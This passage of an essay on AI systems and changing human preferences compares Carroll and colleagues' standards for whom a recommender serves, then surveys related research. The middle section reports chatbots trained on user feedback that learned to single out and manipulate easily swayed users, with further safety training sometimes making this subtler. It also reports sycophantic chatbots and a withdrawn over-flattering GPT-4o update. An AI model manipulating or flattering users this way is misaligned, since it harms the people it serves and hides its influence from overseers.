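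Serving the original self isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Retraining the system may not help, since by then Bob will say he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry but he would hate the life of a poet. A system that serves the original Derek will push him into that life and keep him there even after he regrets it.

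The same numbers in the model can describe influence that seems good or influence that seems bad. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. If we think the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no rule based only on the numbers can be right about both.

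Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table leaves out one, which is to pick one self by hand and always serve it.

| Whom the system serves | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Nudges Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment, over a long period | Yes | No | Yes |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | No |
| The person at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
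| The person at the start | No | Yes | No |
| The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | No |
| The person at each moment, but without changing how they develop | No | No | No |
| Every self the person could become | No | No | No |

A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change a user's preferences gradually, but it also can't account for the later harm its actions cause. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user today and makes him distrust the system afterwards. The system avoids the clickbait only if it looks far enough ahead to foresee that distrust.

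The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The system may act only if every self the person could become finds the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-optimal one. This is the unanimity rule with "do nothing" as the current state. The rule protects Bob and Derek, but tired Diana vetoes the nudge. It also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. If an assistant could turn Ingrid into someone who hates pensions, that possible Ingrid could stop it from helping the actual Ingrid save.

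Describing Bob's mental state as part of the situation doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we have chosen a standard for judging whole histories, we can always rewrite the model with a single fixed reward function, but the rewriting doesn't help us choose the standard. We would likewise have to choose Pettigrew's weights for past, present and future selves, and here the system also influences which future selves there will be.

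### Machines that learn from changing preferences

Some training methods already allow for changing preferences. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son et al., 2024) describes a method that trains a language model on dated comparisons between answers and gives older comparisons less weight. In the paper's experiments, when preferences had changed, this worked better than ignoring the dates, and it worked about as well when they hadn't. The method keeps the model up to date with what people want, but it doesn't distinguish changes the model caused from other changes.

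Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual way to train chatbots resembles serving the preferences a person ends up with, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Further safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

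Real people can also prefer a helper that changes them for the worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

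### Building one utility function

Stuart Armstrong helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. In a 2019 research agenda, he proposed constructing a person's utility function from richer evidence. His method starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons the person makes in her head between situations that differ in only a few ways. Ingrid may prefer wider cover if the price is the same, and a lower price if the cover is the same. Neither preference settles which plan she should have. She may also wish that she worried less about money, which is a preference about her own preferences.

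Armstrong would weight each of a person's partial preferences by how strongly she holds it, adjust those weights according to her wishes about her own preferences, and combine the results into one utility function. To learn about comparisons she hasn't made yet, a helper could ask her brief hypothetical questions, since a long conversation might change her preferences instead of revealing them.

This uses information that Bernheim and Rangel leave out, so it could recommend a plan where their criterion can't. But the recommendation depends on how the helper measures the strength of preferences and puts them on a common scale, and there is no single correct way to do either. Armstrong accepts this and aims for a result that is good enough to avoid disaster. That may be reasonable if most sensible methods lead to similar choices. For Ingrid's health plans they might not, since a small change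 in the weight on price could reverse the recommendation.

### Should a helper serve preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often only when they have to choose, and some of their values may have no common measure. A utility function leaves out those reasons. Expected utility theory also requires preferences to be consistent but sets no standard for which ones are acceptable, so it gives no grounds for objecting to Bob's conversion once he consistently favours it.

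Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that a system can learn a reward function for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade one value against another. They propose that a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and that everyone affected should have a say in what that means. This standard could explain why Bob and Diana seem different even though their numbers are the same. People expect a personal trainer to push them when they are tired, but they don't ask a recommendation system to change their view of the world.

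Preferences still matter under this standard, because a good assistant has to pay attention to what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A good assistant might respect either instruction, so this standard doesn't determine which one it should follow until people agree on when an earlier request is binding. The assistant could ask her at the start how she wants to be able to cancel the rule, for example only with a day's notice, so that she could still change her mind but not on impulse. If it hasn't asked by the time she wants the fast food, it has to decide for itself which request to follow.
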